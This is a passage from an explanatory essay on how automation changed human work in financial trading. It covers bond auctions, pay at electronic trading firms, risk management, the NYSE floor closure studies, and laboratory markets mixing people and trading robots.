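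*Click or Call?* (Hendershott and Madhavan, 2015) compared electronic auctions with phone calls to dealers in the American corporate bond market, using data from 2010 and 2011. Asking more dealers produces more competition, but it also tells more people about the trade. Suppose an investor wants to sell $20 million of a rarely traded bond and asks 20 dealers. The 19 who lose the auction now know that someone has sold a large amount. They may lower their own prices, which makes it harder for the winner to resell the bonds. The winner expects this and bids less. An investor who calls one trusted dealer gives up the competition but keeps the sale quiet.

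The data broadly fit this reasoning. Investors tended to use electronic auctions for smaller trades and for bonds that were easier to sell, such as recent and large issues. They still used the telephone for large or difficult trades. Auctions also worked for many bonds that traded infrequently, so thin trading alone didn't make a human dealer necessary.

The telephone's advantage may not depend on having a person on the line. The investor needs a buyer who will keep quiet and has enough capital to hold the bonds, and a program could ask one dealer as easily as twenty. A human dealer may also remember who bought the same bond last year and might want more. That knowledge is useful, but a firm can record much of it.

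Electronic trading has grown a lot since then. In the mid-2020s Coalition Greenwich, Coalition's successor, estimated that 40–50% of trading in the safer, "investment-grade" American corporate bonds was electronic, as was about a third of trading in riskier ones. Programs answer many of the smaller requests without a person. Human dealers have therefore shifted toward the largest and most awkward trades, as complementarity would predict, but the range of trades left to them has kept shrinking.

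Difficulty is only part of the explanation. In *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), based on interviews with more than 300 people connected with high-frequency trading, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie stresses the power that established dealers had over how trading was organized. In shares and futures, fast electronic firms gained access to the same order books as everyone else. In currencies and American government bonds, large banks kept more of their old place between clients and the rest of the market. A shortage of prices can't be the reason, because these markets are among the most heavily traded in the world. But protecting a bank's position doesn't necessarily protect its traders' jobs, since programs now produce most of the banks' routine currency quotes.

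### Hiring at the electronic firms

While trading floors and bank desks shrank, algorithmic trading firms were hiring. Jump Trading grew from about 350 employees in 2017 to more than 2,000 by early 2026, according to *HFTs and electronic trading firms*, a guide from the finance jobs website eFinancialCareers. Tower Research Capital more than tripled its staff of about 300 over the same period. Hudson River Trading grew from 900 people in 2024 to 1,150 in late 2025. *Does Hudson River Trading pay its best people $100m+?* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the firm had added at least 200 more by September 2026. Citadel Securities grew more slowly, from about 1,700 employees in 2024 to 1,800 in 2025, according to eFinancialCareers.

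Jane Street, a New York firm that makes markets and also trades for itself, made the largest profits. With 3,500 employees, it earned $39.6 billion from trading in 2025, 11 percent more than JPMorgan, its nearest rival, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). It paid its staff $9.38 billion, an average of $2.68 million each and more than twice the 2024 total, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026).

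| Firm | Employees | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue per employee | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 3,500 | $39.6 billion | $11.3 million | $2.7 million |
| Optiver | 2,233 | €4.6 billion | €2.0 million | $0.8 million (London only) |
| Citadel Securities | about 1,800 | $12.2 billion | $6.8 million | over $2 million |
| XTX Markets | over 250 | $5.2 billion | about $20 million | $0.6 million (main company, without partners) |
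| Quadrature | 169 | £2.2 billion | £13 million | £4.6 million |

The figures for Citadel Securities draw on Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Optiver, a market maker based in Amsterdam, published its own revenue and staff numbers. Quadrature's financial year ended in January 2026.

XTX Markets, based in London, shows that large-scale trading doesn't require thousands of people. The firm says it uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 instruments and trades over $250 billion a day, or roughly $1 billion for each employee. Even so, the company that employs most of its British staff grew from 113 to 127 employees in 2025, as McMurray reports in *Pay at XTX Markets rose modestly for most employees*. That 12 percent rise came in a year when revenue rose by about a third.

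By contrast, staff at Quadrature, another London firm, fell from 173 to 169 while revenue rose by almost £1 billion, according to McMurray in *Quiet London quant firm Quadrature paid its staff £4.5m per head*. A drop of four people is too small to show a trend. But Optiver employs far more people than either firm for similar revenue, which suggests that a firm's choice of business affects its headcount as much as the state of the technology does. A firm that handles options, bonds and large client trades in many countries has more exceptions to deal with than one that mostly forecasts the prices of heavily traded instruments.

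Job titles show that human work has moved toward programming. Hudson River Trading calls many of its traders and researchers "algorithm developers", and Quadrature mainly employs "quant developers", who combine mathematics with programming. At DRW, a Chicago trading firm, more than 800 of the 2,000 staff are technologists. The work is often less glamorous than the pay suggests. Davies notes in *Elite quant finance students are on $800k as AI labs want them* that checking datasets for bank holidays has always taken up a surprising amount of a quant's time.

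The same article gives a reason why research jobs might last. Alex Davies of Jump Trading contrasts predicting markets with translating languages. A perfect translation doesn't prompt competitors to change the language, but in trading, rivals copy or counter a successful strategy until it stops making money. Firms therefore need a constant supply of new ideas, which creates lasting demand for research, though not necessarily for human researchers.

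### What the high pay can and can't prove

Complementarity predicts rising pay. Jane Street's revenue per employee rose from $4 million to $11.3 million in three years, as Butcher calculates in *Jane Street's 3,500 employees generated $9m each in profits last year*. Hudson River Trading paid its UK staff an average of about £820,000 in 2025, up from £652,000 the year before, according to McMurray (2026) in *Hudson River Trading paid £820k per head to its UK staff*.

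But part of this money has little to do with people working alongside trading programs. Jane Street also profited from its stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. 2025 was also an exceptionally good year, and the firm reportedly lost $15 billion in July 2026 alone (Butcher, 2026, *Jane Street's big white men with sparse LinkedIn profiles*). Market conditions also matter. *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* (Davies, 2026) attributes strong 2026 results at Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading to choppy, sideways markets, which suit market makers. Quantitative funds had a poor year, although they employ many of the same kinds of mathematicians and programmers.

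Competition for staff pushes pay up too. New graduates joining Hudson River Trading in 2027 could expect about $1 million in their first year, according to anonymous sources in *Pay for electronic trading graduates is soaring* (McMurray, 2026). AI companies want the same people, particularly those with doctorates in machine learning, so trading firms have to match their offers. Trading firms probably wouldn't pay so much for people they didn't need, but pay may rise because outside offers improve rather than because trading jobs become more productive.

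Experienced staff also have bargaining power because they know how a firm makes its money. Several headhunters told Butcher that Hudson River Trading had paid some people more than $100 million, and one said that if the firm didn't pay its best earners, Citadel Securities would. A firm may therefore pay a researcher partly to keep rivals from learning a strategy. That would be a reason to keep paying someone after a program could do the work, at least until the knowledge went out of date.

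Most of the people who gained these jobs are not the ones who lost the old ones. eFinancialCareers' *How much experience do staff at electronic trading firms really have?* (2026) examined the records of 3,771 people registered with American regulators at seven electronic trading firms. They averaged 6.6 years of experience in finance, and more than half had less than five. These records leave out most engineers and some experience gained abroad, but they don't suggest that many of the staff are retrained floor brokers.

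These figures also weaken the version of the rare-events explanation in which firms keep people mainly for their memory of past crises. Most of the registered staff had less than five years in finance in September 2026, so they had never worked through the crash of March 2020. Susquehanna had the most experienced staff of the seven firms, and they averaged only 8.7 years. However, a firm might need only a few veterans to preserve that memory.

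These headcounts show that highly automated firms have mostly chosen to employ more people as they grew, even though their owners would keep any savings from employing fewer. They do not prove that trading as a whole needs more human work than before. The electronic firms have taken business from banks, so the total amount of human work could have fallen while these firms grew.

### The growth of risk departments

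Trading desks used to monitor much of their own risk. In the early 1990s Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of JPMorgan, wanted a short report at 4:15 every afternoon on how much the bank could lose. Its main figure was value-at-risk, or VaR, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. JPMorgan published its method in 1994, and other banks adopted it.

If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, the loss to expect on no more than one day in a hundred is

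VaR = 2.33 × the usual size of a day's price swing × the value of the position

The $10 million holding in the imaginary breakout trade typically moves 1.6 percent, or $160,000, a day. Its VaR is 2.33 × $160,000, or about $373,000, and the fund should lose more than that on two or three trading days a year.

The calculation becomes much less certain for a whole portfolio. If the fund has 100 such holdings and they move independently, most gains and losses cancel out, and the VaR is ten times that of a single holding, about $3.7 million. If they all fall together, it is a hundred times as large, about $37 million. Estimates from past data usually fall somewhere in between, but in a crisis many holdings that normally move separately fall at the same time. Someone has to decide how much weight to give ordinary days relative to crises, and that decision can change the firm's estimated risk by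 a factor of several.

Regulators then made the new department compulsory for many banks. In 1996, international banking rules allowed banks to use their own VaR models to work out how much capital they needed, if a unit independent of the traders controlled the risk. A year earlier, the British bank Barings had collapsed after a trader in Singapore used his control over the office's records to hide his losses. But JPMorgan had built its system before the rule, so banks evidently saw some value in risk managers before regulators required them.

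People soon had to supervise the models. In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance that called for "effective challenge" of models by people with enough skill and independence to find flaws. At a large bank, validators test a model's assumptions, rebuild some of its calculations and compare its forecasts with what happened. This work is a good example of the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, since someone else has to check each additional model. The American government gave "financial risk specialists" their own category when it revised its list of occupations in 2018.

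Risk staff can't react as quickly as trading systems. A faulty program that buys 400 shares at $50 each, 1,000 times a second, would buy $600 million of stock in the 30 seconds a risk manager might take to notice an alarm, understand it and press the kill switch. Automatic limits have to act first, so people do most of their useful work before and after trading.

Risk managers also decide whether to raise a trader's limit. A program can calculate the effect on VaR instantly, but the decision may also depend on whether the trader's explanation makes sense.

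Banks differ in how much they rely on risk figures to make decisions. In *Risk Management and Calculative Cultures* (2009), Anette Mikes studied the risk departments of two large banks. Managers at one showed what she called "quantitative enthusiasm" and used risk figures directly to control and reward the businesses, while "quantitative sceptics" at the other treated the figures as a starting point for discussion. Both banks had access to similar methods, so how much they used human judgment depended partly on what senior managers believed about models.

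### What researchers saw in trading rooms

Around 2000, the sociologists Daniel Beunza and David Stark observed a derivatives trading room at a large investment bank. Its traders practiced arbitrage, looking for securities whose prices seemed out of line with each other. They already relied heavily on models and automated trading, but *Tools of the Trade* (2004) reports that it still mattered who sat near whom. The manager kept computer monitors low so that traders could see one another, and traders at desks with different methods overheard each other's news. A program can send prices to every desk, but these traders also shared their doubts about what the prices meant.

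Beunza and Stark's *From Dissonance to Resonance* (2012) explains how traders used models to check their own opinions. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 before another company offers to buy it for $60 a share, and they then rise to $58. If the shares would fall back to $50 without the deal, the market's implied chance that it will go through is

(58 − 50) ÷ (60 − 50) = 80 percent

If a trader's own research suggests 95 percent and the model's figure is lower, the trader has a useful warning that others may know about a problem. Traders in the room responded to such gaps by searching again for what they had missed, such as an objection from a competition regulator, rather than simply obeying or overruling the model.

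This method worked as long as traders had reached their views separately. But people, like programs, can overlook the same problem. If many traders did so, each one's purchases pushed the price up, and the higher price reassured the rest. Beunza and Stark's main example is General Electric's planned purchase of Honeywell. Many arbitrage traders bet on the deal and lost heavily when the European Commission blocked it in 2001.

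Merger traders still made their own decisions, but people at high-frequency firms can't take part in individual trades, and the hard part is often leaving the program alone. In *High-Frequency Trader Subjectivity*, a study of how such traders see their own role, Borch and Lange (2017) found that traders became attached to the algorithms they had built. Emotion was still present, even though supporters of algorithms often say that they take it out of trading. A good trader had to resist both that attachment and the urge to interfere when the algorithm lost money.

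Arithmetic shows why they need such discipline. Suppose a strategy makes money on 55 percent of days and each day's result is independent of the others. The chance of losing money on five particular days in a row is 0.45⁵, or slightly under 2 percent. Over a year of 250 trading days, though, the strategy will on average have two or three losing runs of at least five days. A trader who switched it off after every such run would keep stopping a good strategy for no reason.

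The same losses could also mean that the strategy no longer works, and a few days of results aren't enough to tell the two cases apart. An override is easier to justify when the trader has outside information, such as a warning from the exchange, and isn't just reacting to the day's losses. Traders can guard against hasty overrides by agreeing, before losses begin, how large a loss should trigger a review.

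Firms disagree about how far to trust their models. Kristian Bondo Hansen interviewed traders, portfolio managers, data scientists and programmers for *Model Talk* (2021), which discusses calculative cultures. Some of the people he describes strongly trusted models and saw human intervention mainly as a source of error, while others treated models as fallible tools and wanted room to use their own judgment. Hansen argues that machine learning changes where people use judgment. When people can't follow how a model reaches its decisions, they have less basis for questioning a particular trade, and they use their judgment more in choosing, testing and monitoring the model.

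In *The Virtue of Simplicity* (2020), Hansen found that many quants preferred simple models even when more complex ones were available. A complex model can fit accidental patterns in past prices and then fail on new data, and its users may struggle to work out why. A simple model is easier to question and repair. This preference helps people keep control, but it may reduce profit. If a firm turns down a more profitable model because its staff can't understand it, the lost profit is part of the cost of keeping them in the loop, on top of their pay.

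## Experiments that removed people or gave them trading robots

Fieldwork shows how traders use their judgment, but not what would have happened without them. Natural experiments can help, because an outside event changes conditions in some markets but not others. On March 23, 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, but trading continued electronically. Earlier emergencies, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, had stopped all trading on the exchange.

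Floor brokers couldn't trade at all during the closure. The designated market makers (DMMs), the specialists' successors, kept operating remotely, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Trading without the floor

The exchange's researchers compared the month before the closure with the three and a half weeks after it and found that bid-ask spreads were wider without the floor. But share prices fell at a record pace in the first period and recovered in the second, so the comparison mixes the effect of closing the floor with that of the pandemic. Trading became more expensive everywhere. SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, a note from an American securities industry association, reports that average spreads rose 53 percent.

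A method called difference-in-differences tries to separate the two effects. It takes the change in New York and subtracts the change in a similar market that had no floor to close, in this case the fully electronic Nasdaq:

effect of the closure = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Suppose the average spread rose from 8 to 14 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in New York and from 9 to 13 on Nasdaq. Nasdaq did not close a floor, so the estimated effect of New York's closure is its 6-point increase minus Nasdaq's 4-point increase, or 2 basis points.

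This comparison works only if the two groups of stocks would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which was far from certain in March 2020. Hu and Murphy (2020) point out in *Vestigial Tails?* that many companies listed in New York faced supply problems that Nasdaq's technology companies largely escaped.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used this method and concluded that the floor was worth having. When the floor closed, spreads widened relative to the control stocks, by 11 percent according to Rearick's *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE*. Pricing errors, the short-lived gaps between a stock's price and its estimated true value, also grew, by 2–6 percent according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023).

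For the imaginary fund that buys 200,000 shares at $50, paying half of a two-cent spread on every share costs $2,000. An 11 percent increase adds $220, which is very little on a $10 million order but adds up across a whole market. In 2020 the exchange claimed that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, though the exchange also had an interest in defending its floor.

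An early draft of the floor study, which Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes, divided the trading day into half hours. The floor made the most difference around the opening and closing auctions. Brogaard and his coauthors thought this was because routine tasks are the easiest to automate, and finding a single opening price after a night of news is one of the least routine.

The floor reopened in stages, which can help explain why it is useful. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the usual number, returned on May 26, and the first DMMs followed on June 17. If the floor only gives brokers access to special order types, trading should improve as soon as they return. If its value depends on brokers and DMMs talking to each other, trading should not improve fully until both groups are back. From these two partial reopenings, Brogaard and colleagues concluded that people meeting in person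 exchange valuable information that algorithms lack.

Much of that information is probably mundane, such as who still seems to have shares to sell, and could be sent in a message just as well. But an investor with a large order may tell only someone it trusts to keep quiet, as in the bond market. Dominik Roesch, one of the three economists, gave a second reason: clients can leave a broker some latitude over how to trade. Clients could in principle give a program the same latitude if they were confident about how the program would use it.

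On the day floor brokers returned to the exchange, shares in the car rental company Hertz and the airline group LATAM opened late after regulatory halts. NYSE (2020) reported that the brokers handled more than 27 percent of the volume in each stock's opening auction. Clients evidently wanted a person involved when the price was especially uncertain, though the figure doesn't show that they got a better price.

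### Late orders at the close

Hu and Murphy examined the New York Stock Exchange's closing auction, whose rules gave floor brokers a large advantage. Ordinary investors had to enter their closing orders by 3:50 p.m. and generally couldn't change them after that. Brokers could add, change or cancel "D-Orders" for their clients until ten seconds before the market closed at 4:00.

The exchange also published a running estimate of the closing price from 3:45, but excluded D-Orders until 3:55. For those ten minutes, most investors saw an estimate that omitted about a third of the eventual volume. On Nasdaq, nobody could cancel or change a closing order after 3:50, and the published estimate included every order received so far.

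Hu and Murphy compared the two auctions for stocks in the S&P 500 index from May 2011 to October 2018.

| Closing auction | New York | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated closing price, just before 3:55 | over 105 basis points | about 10 basis points |
| Share of the final volume already matched, just before 3:55 | 58% | 98% |
| Share of the auction's price change that reversed by the next morning | 66% | 27% |

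The last row matters most to investors, because funds use closing prices to value their holdings. Suppose late selling pushes a stock from $50 down to $49.90 in the auction. If the company is worth less, the price should stay down. In New York it typically recovered almost 7 of the 10 cents by the next morning, compared with less than 3 on Nasdaq. Sellers in New York seem to have received a poor price because there were too few buyers in the last few minutes.

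The floor's closure removed D-Orders overnight. Ordinary orders to trade at the closing price rose from 50 to 70 percent of auction volume as many clients switched to them. The share of volume the exchange had matched by 3:55 rose from about 56 to 84 percent, then fell back to 55 percent when the brokers returned. The estimated closing price became more accurate by over 100 basis points, relative to Nasdaq.

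These figures show that investors had better information before the auction. The 2020 draft had weaker evidence about the closing price itself. Overnight reversals became smaller during the closure, but not by enough to rule out chance. The later version of *Vestigial Tails?*, accepted by the journal *Management Science*, makes a stronger claim, citing the closure as support for a causal link between late orders and less efficient prices. It also finds that large last-minute imbalances explain the stronger reversals in New York, particularly in stocks where high brokers' fees may discourage competition.

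The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) advertises its mix of people and computers as especially stable in turbulent markets. Hu and Murphy tested this on "triple witching" days, when several kinds of derivatives expire together and closing volume jumps. For each standard deviation of extra volume, the estimated closing price became less accurate by 13.7 basis points on the NYSE and by 2.6 on Nasdaq. This is evidence against the idea that people on the floor steady the auction under stress. However, traders know these dates years in advance, so the test covers heavy volume but little surprise.

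The closure also tested whether floor brokers survive only because of this privilege. They lost their closing business, which fits that explanation, but the exchange wouldn't let them trade, so they could hardly have kept it. Their return is more informative. On the first day back, D-Orders made up 19.1 percent of closing volume, compared with the usual 32.9 percent, according to SIFMA. Only a quarter of the brokers were present, so each handled, on average, more than twice the usual share. Clients seem to have wanted the right to trade late more than a particular broker's attention, though a single day is thin evidence.

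The privilege was also valuable to the exchange, which charged extra for D-Orders. Hu and Murphy estimate that these orders brought in $52–101 million in fees in 2018.

### How both findings can be true

Brogaard and colleagues mainly measured spreads and pricing errors across the trading day, while Hu and Murphy measured how well the closing auction worked. A trading floor could easily improve trading during the day and harm the closing auction. At 11 a.m., a broker who has a buyer and hears that another client wants to sell can match the two and save both money. But at 3:52 p.m., shortly before the close, the same broker can hold back a large order that other traders would want to know about.

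Hu and Murphy also suggest that the brokers' privilege may partly subsidize the DMM firms, which have staff on the floor and a duty to quote narrow spreads during the day. But they note that brokers and DMMs run separate businesses, so this explanation is incomplete without a way for the brokers' privilege to benefit the DMM firms.

Roesch says auction quality fell without the floor, while Hu and Murphy say it improved. The two studies used different measures, so both can be right. An auction can give traders better advance information and still take place in a more volatile market.

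Nasdaq's economists, who had an obvious interest in the matter, argued that human market makers in New York weren't helping investors in stressed markets. But one of their comparisons suggests the floor helped, because New York fell further behind Nasdaq after the floor closed. Markets Media's *Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets* reports that spreads ahead of the close were 13 percent lower on Nasdaq than in New York while the floor was open, and 25 percent lower after it shut.

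Hu and Murphy propose including D-Orders in the published estimates from the beginning, which would probably keep the benefits of the floor and remove the harm. Other investors would see the orders sooner, but brokers could still talk to each other and clients could still change their minds late. The harm comes from a rule about who may do what and when, so a program with the same privilege would probably do as much harm as a person.

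During the closure, the DMMs' staff still supervised their algorithms remotely and clients' traders still decided what to buy, so it was not a test of trading without people. The closure removed the brokers' work, the contact between people on the floor and the manual side of the auctions. The exchange continued to run the auctions electronically even after the first brokers came back. The closure also coincided with nine of the most volatile weeks in the history of the stock market, while people were learning to work from home.

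### Earlier changes to the New York floor

Researchers had tried to measure the value of floor traders long before the pandemic, most simply by comparing floor trades with electronic ones. *The Economic Value of a Trading Floor* (Handa, Schwartz and Tiwari, 2004) did this for the American Stock Exchange, measuring the cost of a trade by comparing its price with the market price a little later. Floor trades cost −3.06 basis points on average, and electronic trades cost 4.43. The negative figure means that prices tended to move in the client's favor after the trade. But brokers could choose when to trade, and clients chose which orders to give them, so some of the difference may come from the orders themselves.

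Robert Battalio, Andrew Ellul and Robert Jennings found a better test in 2007. The New York exchange sometimes moved a stock to another place on the floor, which broke up the working relationships between its specialist and brokers. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) summarizes their finding that trading costs rose before a move, stayed high just after it, and returned to their old level over the following three months.

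One explanation from economic theory is that brokers and specialists have a reason to treat each other fairly when they expect to meet again. A broker who knows that a stock is about to fall can profit once by selling it to an unsuspecting specialist, but the next day the specialist can offer that broker worse prices or share less information. The specialist can also quote a narrower spread to people who have proved reliable.

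If new relationships take about three months to form, some of the harm in 2020 may also have been temporary. The floor was shut for only nine weeks, so nobody knows whether its traders would have found other ways to exchange information if it had stayed shut longer.

Two other changes replaced manual steps with software. Until 2003, clerks typed in the best buying and selling prices for each stock and could barely keep up. That year, the exchange began publishing a new quote automatically whenever the order book changed. It started with six large stocks on January 29, added more than 200 over the next two months, and had switched the rest by May 27.

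Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used this staggered timetable to study 1,082 stocks, comparing those that already had automatic quotes with those still waiting for them. Electronic messages about the largest stocks increased by about half, a sign that trading programs had become more active. Spreads in large stocks narrowed. They found no reliable effect in small stocks, possibly because most of those switched over together at the end, leaving little to compare them with.

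The savings came from a fall in adverse selection, the losses a market maker suffers by trading with someone who knows more. If good news arrives and an old offer to sell at $50.01 is still in the book, a faster trader will buy before the market maker can withdraw it. Quicker feedback let programs cancel more of these stale offers. In the largest stocks, a typical increase in algorithmic trading lowered this cost by about 1.2 basis points, when the average half-spread was 3.62 basis points. Investors didn't receive the whole benefit because the firms supplying the quotes earned more per trade than before, which surprised Hendershott and colleagues.

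The second change widened spreads instead. The Hybrid Market's automatic execution reached individual stocks between October 2006 and January 2007. Hendershott and Moulton matched 500 New York stocks with 500 Nasdaq stocks of similar size and price. In the month after the switch, floor traders' share of New York volume fell from 15 to 11 percent. Effective spreads, which use the prices traders actually got, rose by 0.53 basis points relative to Nasdaq in all but the smallest fifth of stocks. That was an increase of almost 10 percent, or about $265 on the imaginary $10 million order.

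In exchange, trading became much faster. The average wait for an order dropped from about seven seconds to two in the largest stocks, and from 37 seconds to 16 in the smallest. A fund that sends out hundreds of child orders a day might pay $265 for the faster trading, but a small investor who trades once a month would hardly notice it.

Hendershott and Moulton attributed the wider spreads to the decline of the floor. In trades among floor members alone, prices began to move further against whoever had supplied the shares, and they took this as a sign that cooperation was breaking down. But those trades made up less than 2 percent of volume. More importantly, they assumed in their calculation that the Hybrid Market affected spreads only by reducing floor trading. This is doubtful, because the Hybrid Market also let fast traders hit outdated quotes almost at once.

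The published version emphasizes speed more than the 2007 draft did. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, report that market orders took 10 seconds to execute before the change and less than one second afterwards. They still find that spreads widened because of greater adverse selection, but also that prices became more efficient, a finding absent from the draft.

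Speed may also explain why the 2003 change seems to have made trading cheaper, while the change in 2006 and 2007 made it more expensive. In 2003, software replaced a person in a clerical step and helped the people and firms offering quotes keep them up to date. In 2006 and 2007, software helped others trade against those quotes before a person could react.

### The trading halt of July 2015

A technical fault stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for more than three and a half hours on July 8, 2015, while the other American exchanges stayed open. In the same week, a separate fault had halted another exchange, which relied on market makers with no special duty to quote. Adam Clark-Joseph, Mao Ye and Chao Zi compared the two halts in *Designated Market Makers Still Matter* (2017).

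Trading became more costly across the whole market when the halt in New York removed the DMMs, but conditions in the rest of the market didn't change when another halt closed the voluntary market makers' exchange. The second halt makes the comparison much stronger because it shows that losing just any exchange doesn't raise trading costs elsewhere.

The experiment supports giving some firms duties to quote, along with privileges that make the duties worth accepting. It doesn't show whether a person has to be involved, because in 2015 the DMMs traded mostly by algorithm, and the exchange's rules require them to use algorithms to maintain their quotes during the day.

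### People against robots in the laboratory

In a real market, nobody knows exactly what a share is worth or how much traders could have made. Experimenters can know both if they design the market themselves. They might assign one participant a value of $3 for a token and another a cost of $2 for supplying it. If the two trade at $2.40, the buyer earns 60 cents and the seller 40. The experimenters can then calculate the most that all the participants could have earned together and compare it with what they did earn.

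In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced all the human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. As long as the programs couldn't trade at a loss, they captured close to 100 percent of the possible gains. The rules of the auction may therefore explain much of the good results that people credit to traders.

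In 2001, IBM researchers Rajarshi Das, James Hanson, Jeffrey Kephart and Gerald Tesauro put people and trading programs into the same auction for the first time. Their paper, *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, describes sessions with six people and six programs. The programs adjusted their bids and offers based on which earlier ones had led to trades.

When people and programs traded in the same market, the programs consistently earned significantly more. IBM's researchers hadn't expected this, because in earlier experiments people trading only with people and programs trading only with programs had both earned close to the maximum. Prices in the mixed market also stayed further from their theoretical level than in markets with only people or only programs.

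IBM had given all the traders new orders at the start of each trading period, but real clients don't send orders on a shared timetable. In a 2011 study for the British government's Foresight project, Marco De Luca, Charlotte Szostek, John Cartlidge and Dave Cliff instead fed orders to traders throughout the session. They concluded that IBM's timetable partly explained the robots' lead.

The same group then varied the robots' speed. *Too Fast Too Furious* (2012) found that faster trading agents can make a market less efficient. This fits the experience of the Hybrid Market, where quicker execution raised the cost of trading, although we can't tell from a handful of volunteers in a university room how large the effect would be on an exchange.

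All these robots were simple programs, far less capable than the AI systems trading firms can use now, and most participants were not professional traders. The IBM result is a reasonable guide to who wins when a fixed program and an amateur do the same narrow task, but it offers little evidence about research, risk limits or what to do when a data feed fails.

### People in charge of robots

Another kind of laboratory market is better suited to studying human judgment, because people in it reliably make expensive mistakes. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams introduced it in 1988. In a common version, participants trade an asset that pays an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 periods and is worthless afterwards. Its value therefore starts at 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 and falls by 24 cents each period. Everyone has the information to work this out, yet prices usually rise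 well above the asset's value and then crash.

Some of this error comes from confusion, and some from uncertainty about other people. A participant who knows that the asset is worth $2 might still pay $3 in the hope that someone else will pay $4. Eizo Akiyama, Nobuyuki Hanaki and Ryuichiro Ishikawa separated the two causes in *It Is Not Just Confusion!* (2017) by comparing markets of six people with markets in which one person traded with five computer programs. Judging by participants' first price forecasts, the two causes contributed about equally to the error.

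Just expecting to trade with a program can change how people trade. Mike Farjam and Oliver Kirchkamp found in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (2018) that bubbles were clearly smaller when human traders expected algorithmic traders to be present. People may be less willing to buy an overpriced asset in the hope of reselling it to a greater fool when the next buyer could be a machine.

The effect of trading robots also depends on how they trade. Martin Angerer, Tibor Neugebauer and Jason Shachat tested several kinds in *Arbitrage Bots in Experimental Asset Markets* (2023). Participants traded two related assets, and the robots profited whenever the two prices drifted apart. Every kind of robot brought the two prices closer together, but only a robot that made offers, rather than just accepting them, also brought prices closer to what the assets were worth. The robots' profits came out of the participants'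 earnings.

The researchers controlled the robots in those experiments, whereas people at a trading firm choose the programs and decide when to run them. Elena Asparouhova, Peter Bossaerts and colleagues studied human control of robots in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (2024), reporting what they call the first experiment of its kind. Participants could start trading robots whenever they liked and could still trade by hand.

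Markets where people had trading robots showed no less mispricing than markets where everyone traded manually. Emotion does not affect how a robot follows its instructions, but its owner still chooses those instructions and when to switch it on. Someone who mistakenly expects the price to keep rising can use a robot to buy more quickly. This result is some evidence against the view that putting a person in charge of a program combines the strengths of both.

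The experiment is weaker evidence against human supervisors than it may seem. Its benchmark is people trading by hand, so it doesn't show whether the robots would have priced the asset better without their owners. The participants also had only a short session to learn the task and modest sums at stake. A trading firm tests a program for weeks or months, sets hard limits on it and has someone other than its owner watch it. The result is therefore more informative about the person who decides to switch a program on than about the person whose job is to stop it.

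## Whether clients pay for people: fund returns, flows and choice experiments

A fund might keep human supervisors because its clients want a person there, even if the supervisors add nothing to returns. Studies can test this by checking whether clients pay more for human supervision, or stay longer after a loss, when a program performs equally well. Performance has to be equal because a client who pays extra for a manager with higher returns is only paying for results.

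### Paying for peace of mind

Investors pay for something besides returns. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) cites estimates that the average mutual fund trails the market by about 0.65 percentage points a year after fees. Some studies put the shortfall at 2 percentage points when they count all fees, including those paid to advisers who choose the funds.

They explain this by comparing financial advice to medicine. Many people know little about investing and are too nervous to buy shares on their own. A manager they trust makes the risk feel smaller, and they will pay for that even if the advice is generic. This trust comes from personal relationships, advertising and friends' recommendations rather than from past returns.

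In their model, an investor divides savings between a bank account and a risky investment. The share that goes into the risky investment is

share = (*R* − *f*) ÷ (*a* × *v*)

Here *R* is the return the investor expects above the bank's interest rate, *f* is the manager's fee, *v* is the variance of the return, and *a* is the investor's anxiety about taking risk with this manager. Suppose *R* is 6 percent, the fee is 1 percent and the variance is 0.04, roughly that of the stock market. An investor with $100,000 and an *a* of 2.5 invests $50,000 and expects to earn $2,500 a year more than at the bank, after paying $500 in fees. If the manager made them twice as anxious, they would invest only $25,000.

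An index fund with almost no fee would have earned the same investor nearly $3,000. But in the model, investors are too afraid to take risk on their own, so their realistic alternative is a bank account, and the expensive manager leaves them better off.

When two managers compete for clients, each charges

fee = *θ* ÷ (1 + *θ*) × *R* ÷ 2

where *θ* measures how unevenly investors trust the two, from 0 to 1. If everyone trusts both equally, competition drives the fee to zero. With *R* at 6 percent, a *θ* of 0.5 gives a fee of 1 percent, and a *θ* of 1 gives 1.5 percent, a quarter of the expected return. The investor's general level of anxiety doesn't appear in the formula. A manager can charge only for the *extra* anxiety a client would feel with a competitor.

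The model doesn't require the trusted party to choose the investments. A person can reassure clients while a program does all the trading, and a company whose program people trusted more than its rivals' could also charge for that trust. So the model better explains why financial advisers earn a good living than why a quantitative fund would keep people near its trading system.

Reassurance doesn't always lead to better decisions. Clients invest more in whatever they expect to do well and pay higher fees on it, so managers profit from selling what is fashionable. Gennaioli and colleagues give the example of the internet bubble, when managers had good reason to offer technology stocks they knew were overpriced.

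### Returns with and without a manager's judgment

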